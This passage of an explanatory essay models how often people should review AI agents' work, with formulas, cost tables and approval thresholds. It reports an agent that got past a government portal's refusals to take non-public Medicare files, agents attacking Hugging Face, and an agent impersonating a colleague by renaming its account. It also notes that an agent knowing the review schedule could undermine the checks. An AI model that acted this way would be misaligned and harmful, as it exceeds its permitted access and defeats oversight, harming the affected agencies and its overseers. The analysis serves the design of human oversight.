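During a review, the agent can either wait or carry on with the next part of the task. Waiting costs almost nothing, because an idle agent uses little computing, but it delays the result.

Computing has a similar choice. Some machines can continue a calculation while they save it, usually at reduced speed. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues give the best interval in that case. If g is the speed during a save as a fraction of normal speed, the interval is

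k = √(2(1 − g)cM)

If the program stops completely while it saves, g is 0 and the formula is the same as Young's. If it runs at half speed while it saves, the best interval is about 30% shorter. If saving doesn't slow the program at all, g is 1 and the formula gives an interval of zero, so the program should save constantly.

An agent that keeps working during a review is like the last case only in terms of time. The reviewer must still be paid for every minute, so c remains part of the cost. The 2 in the formula is also specific to crashes. With silent errors, a rejection discards the whole reviewed interval and any work the agent has since built on it.

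The table shows the average time from start to finish for the 16-hour task. It assumes perfect recall, an agent that works four times as fast as a person, and a reviewer who starts immediately.

| Interval | Agent waits during reviews | Agent works on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour of work | 8.6 h | 4.8 h |
| 2 hours of work | 7.7 h | 5.4 h |
| 4 hours of work | 8.0 h | 6.5 h |
| 8 hours of work | 10.0 h | 9.2 h |
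| 16 hours of work | 17.3 h | 17.3 h |

With a 4-hour interval, the agent finishes four hours' worth of work in an hour, and the review takes 30 minutes. The task needs at least four reviews, and the agent saves an hour and a half by continuing to work during the first three. When the reviewer rejects an interval, the agent also loses the two hours' worth of work it did during the review. This happens about once per task and adds about $10 to the bill.

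As in computing, the fastest schedule has shorter intervals when work continues during the checks than when it pauses. If the agent keeps working during hourly reviews, the task takes 4.8 hours, but the reviewer is busy for 4.3 of them and the bill is more than $500. That is about $150 more than with a 4-hour interval, for a result an hour and a half sooner, so the choice depends on the deadline.

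In practice, reviewers are often in meetings or asleep. If the reviewer takes two hours to respond, an agent that keeps working will produce another eight hours' worth of work. A rejection would discard it all, but with a 25% chance of rejection and a price of $5 per hour of work, the expected loss is only $10. The larger loss comes after an acceptance, because the next review covers at least eight hours of work instead of four. Limiting the agent to one interval ahead avoids this and still uses most of the waiting time.

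*The Intervention Penalty* (2026) suggests that frequent human intervention can also make coding agents perform worse, much as micromanagement does with employees. Its evidence is a simulation built around that hypothesis, so the size of the effect in real agents is unknown. If each interruption did cause a fixed loss, it would act like a higher fixed review cost and favour longer intervals, or reviews during which the agent keeps working.

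Letting the agent keep working during a review loses this little only while a rollback can undo everything it has done since the last accepted point. An agent that might send an e-mail or change a customer's data should wait for its reviewer before doing so.

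## When a rollback cannot undo the damage

A rollback restores an agent's own files, but not what the agent changed elsewhere. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited for an answer until the run ended. Returning the agent to an earlier save would not have changed the account's name back. A restored agent may also repeat actions that already took effect, such as payments.

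Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs. Restoring the agent's state would have been enough in only 35 of them. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so the agent would have repeated it. A language model made these judgements, and nobody reran the agents to test them. None of the runs changed a shared system, so they provide little evidence about damage outside the agent. A case from 2026 better shows how such damage develops.

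### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending obtained non-public files from an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses e-mails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

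| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 a.m. | The agent retrieves the files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the e-mail in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |

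The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* dates the breach to 18 June, which was still the date in the United States when it happened. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) puts the discovery on 11 August, a day before the date in the table. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) dates the breach to 18 July, which appears to be a mistake.

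OpenAI came across the breach while rechecking old runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. No scheduled review had found it, and the Australian government had not noticed it either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on 24 September and said that an investigation would examine why government systems had missed it.

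The direct damage seems to have been small. OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles calling the impact "relatively minor". The information is now public anyway. The government closed the portal, moved the data to a more secure system and set up a taskforce.

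Officials also complained about the delay, and Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and called the company's response "not good enough". On 10 November the government accepted all the recommendations of a review of the incident. These include requiring AI companies to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government also plans a regulator that can impose penalties.

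### Harm that happens at once

The harm happened once, when the agent accessed the files. A review an hour later would have found the files already copied, just as the August review did.

Let H be the average one-off harm per error, counting most errors as zero because a rollback undoes them. Errors occur once every M units of work, so this harm costs H/M per unit. For silent errors that spoil the whole interval, the overhead becomes

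c/k + wk/M + H/M

The last term doesn't contain k, so reviewing more often doesn't reduce it, and the best interval is the same as before. Suppose one error in 50 does $1,000 of damage that nobody can undo. H is then $20. With 14 hours between errors, as in the priced example, that adds $1.43 to the cost of each hour of work.

This result is approximate, because redoing rejected work gives the agent another chance to do harm. The exact cost per hour of finished work is

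(c/k + r + w + H/M) · exp(k/M)

Here H/M is in effect added to the price of the agent's work. An H of $20 shortens the best interval from 3.6 hours by only about nine minutes. If the average error did $1,000 of damage, the best interval would fall to 1.6 hours. But switching to the shorter interval would lower the total cost only from $116 to $107 per hour, and at least $71 of either figure would be harm that no later review can prevent. When one-off harm is this large, stopping the harmful actions makes more sense than adjusting the review schedule.

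### Harm that grows until someone notices

Other harms get worse while the error goes unnoticed. For example, if an agent enters a wrong price in an online shop, the shop loses money on every order until someone corrects it.

Let g be the harm added for each unit of work done between the error and its discovery. An error is equally likely anywhere in the interval, so on average the agent does k/2 more units of work before the review. Each error then causes gk/2 of harm, and the overhead is

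c/k + wk/M + gk/(2M)

Setting the slope to zero gives

k = √(cM/(w + g/2))

Only half of g counts because the harm starts at the error, whereas the agent has to redo the whole interval. If the reviewer also has to read the redone work, the sum in the denominator becomes w + r + g/2. In the priced example, the simple formula gives an interval of 4.2 hours when the harm doesn't grow. The interval falls to 3.6 hours if g is $10 per hour of work, and to 2.5 hours if g is $50.

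When an error does more harm the longer it goes unnoticed, reviews that miss it make the harm much worse. If each review has an independent 50% chance of catching the error, the error survives one review on average. It then goes unnoticed for an average of one and a half intervals instead of half an interval, and does three times as much harm.

The Medicare case may have involved growing harm too. The agent had found a vulnerability in the portal, and OpenAI didn't tell the government about it for 83 days. Someone else could have exploited it in that time, although Albanese said there was no evidence of a wider compromise. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said attackers used to need about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected vulnerability and now need about 10 hours, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. If so,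 most of the risk from an open vulnerability may come long before a review weeks later.

More frequent reviews would have shortened only the 54-day period before OpenAI discovered the breach. OpenAI then took another 29 days to send its e-mail. A reporting delay, like restart time, does not change how often to review. But if the harm grew evenly over the 83 days, reporting the breach on the day of discovery would have prevented about a third of the harm with almost no extra effort. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI would now notify those affected even before it fully understood an incident.

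The formula measures growing harm in units of the agent's work, but in a case like this one the harm grows with calendar time, even after the agent has stopped. Short review intervals then help little if the last review comes weeks late. OpenAI has since begun to monitor models in real time during tests, with an alarm that sounds if they misuse the internet. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this allowed the company to tell the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours. Such an alarm limits growing harm, but it may still sound too late to prevent a one-off harm.

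### When to ask before an action

To prevent a one-off harm, someone has to check the action before the agent carries it out. Suppose the action is wrong with probability p and does harm H if it is wrong. Without a check, the expected loss is pH. With a check that costs b and catches a wrong action with probability q, the expected cost is b + (1 − q)pH. The check is worthwhile if

b + (1 − q)pH < pH, or qpH > b

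So the agent should ask when the recall, multiplied by the probability that the action is wrong and by the harm, exceeds the cost of asking. If a check costs $5, 0.5% of such actions are wrong and recall is 0.6, the threshold is

H = $5/(0.6 × 0.005) = about $1,670

The table shows the threshold for other values, again with a $5 check.

| Share of actions that are wrong | Recall 0.3 | Recall 0.6 | Recall 0.9 |
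|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $16,700 | $8,300 | $5,600 |
| 0.5% | $3,300 | $1,670 | $1,100 |
| 5% | $330 | $170 | $110 |

The cost of asking should include any delay while the agent waits and any good actions the reviewer blocks. If the reviewer wrongly blocks 6% of good actions, about the rate in the web studies, and each mistake costs $20 to sort out, the average check costs $6.19 instead of $5. This raises the threshold from $1,670 to about $2,060.

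Nobody can estimate p and H separately for every action, so the rule has to apply to classes of actions, such as payments or messages to customers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a scheme in which an agent gains authority step by step within one class. A good record in one class doesn't count in another, and some approvals are always required. This fits the formula because a good record is evidence of a low p for one kind of action, and a high enough H can justify a check even when p is very low.

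Jarmak also distinguishes a review that only gives advice from a gate that can stop the action. If the agent can go ahead after a rejection, q is close to zero however good the reviewer's judgement is. The Medicare case shows why the gate can't depend on the agent's cooperation. Albanese said the portal had refused the agent's requests and the agent "found a way around those blocks". The task was also ordinary research, so a list of risky actions that covered only payments and e-mails would not have included what the agent did. A rule that sent every refused request for non-public data to a person might have helped, if the agent could not continue without an answer.

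The threshold also depends on whose losses count. Much of the cost of the Medicare breach fell on the Australian government, which had to investigate it and move the data. A company that counted only its own losses would set H too low and ask too rarely. The planned penalties would shift some of these costs onto the company that runs the agent.

### Combining approvals with reviews

Periodic reviews and approvals deal with different errors. A review can find a wrong assumption that affects a hundred harmless-looking steps, which someone who approves single actions would probably miss. An approval can stop a payment that a review would find only after the money had gone. If the agent takes n risky actions per unit of work, the overhead of using both is

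c/k + (w + r + g/2)k/M + r + n(b + (1 − q)pH)

The interval k appears only in the first two terms, so a company can choose the two kinds of check separately. Suppose a task has 250 actions, two of them irreversible, with $5,000 at stake in each of those two. With the same values of b, p and q as before, the expected harm without approvals is $50. Asking for approval of the two irreversible actions costs $10 and reduces the expected harm to $20, a net saving of $20. Asking for approval of all 250 actions would cost $1,250.

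The two kinds of check aren't fully separate when an action depends on earlier work. An e-mail may be wrong because it reports the result of a faulty calculation, and a person who reads only the e-mail may have no way of noticing. With an error every 14 hours on average, four hours of unreviewed work have a 25% chance of containing at least one error, much more than the 0.5% above, so it is better to review the work before approving the message. At the prices in the worked example, reviewing four hours of work costs $50. With a recall of 0.6, the review is worthwhile for this purpose alone if a wrong e-mail would do more than about $330 of harm. If a review is due soon anyway, doing it early costs even less.

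Some irreversible actions can also wait. If the agent queues its e-mails until the next review, a rollback can delete them. This turns a one-off harm into ordinary lost work, but it delays the messages.

The main objection to approvals is that frequent requests wear down reviewers' attention, and in experiments reviewers already miss about half of the errors. Someone who receives 250 requests per task may well approve them all without reading them. If requests about harmless actions lowered recall from 0.6 to 0.2, reviewers would catch fewer errors in the necessary requests too, and the threshold in the example would rise from $1,670 to $5,000.

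However, few actions need approval. By Anthropic's count, fewer than one in a hundred appear irreversible, and many of those would put less than $1,670 at stake. In Wang and colleagues' example of the renamed account, only two of the agent's 98 actions changed anything outside its own state. These were renaming the account and messaging the wrong person, and asking a reviewer to approve them would have caused little fatigue.

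This answers only part of the objection, because even when requests are rare, nearly all of them are harmless. If 0.5% of risky actions are wrong, the reviewer sees 199 good ones for each bad one and may stop looking closely. A company could measure how closely the reviewer looks by occasionally inserting a request it knows to be wrong.

All of these calculations also assume that errors are independent of the checks, which may not hold for an agent that knows the schedule.

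For very large harms, one approval isn't enough. With a recall of 0.6, 40% of the expected harm remains after the check, or $2,000 per action if $1 million is at stake. A second reviewer who misses errors independently of the first would be worth another $5 once H, the harm at stake, exceeds about $4,200. If both reviewers are likely to miss the same error, or if the remaining risk is still too high, it is safer not to give the agent access to the action.
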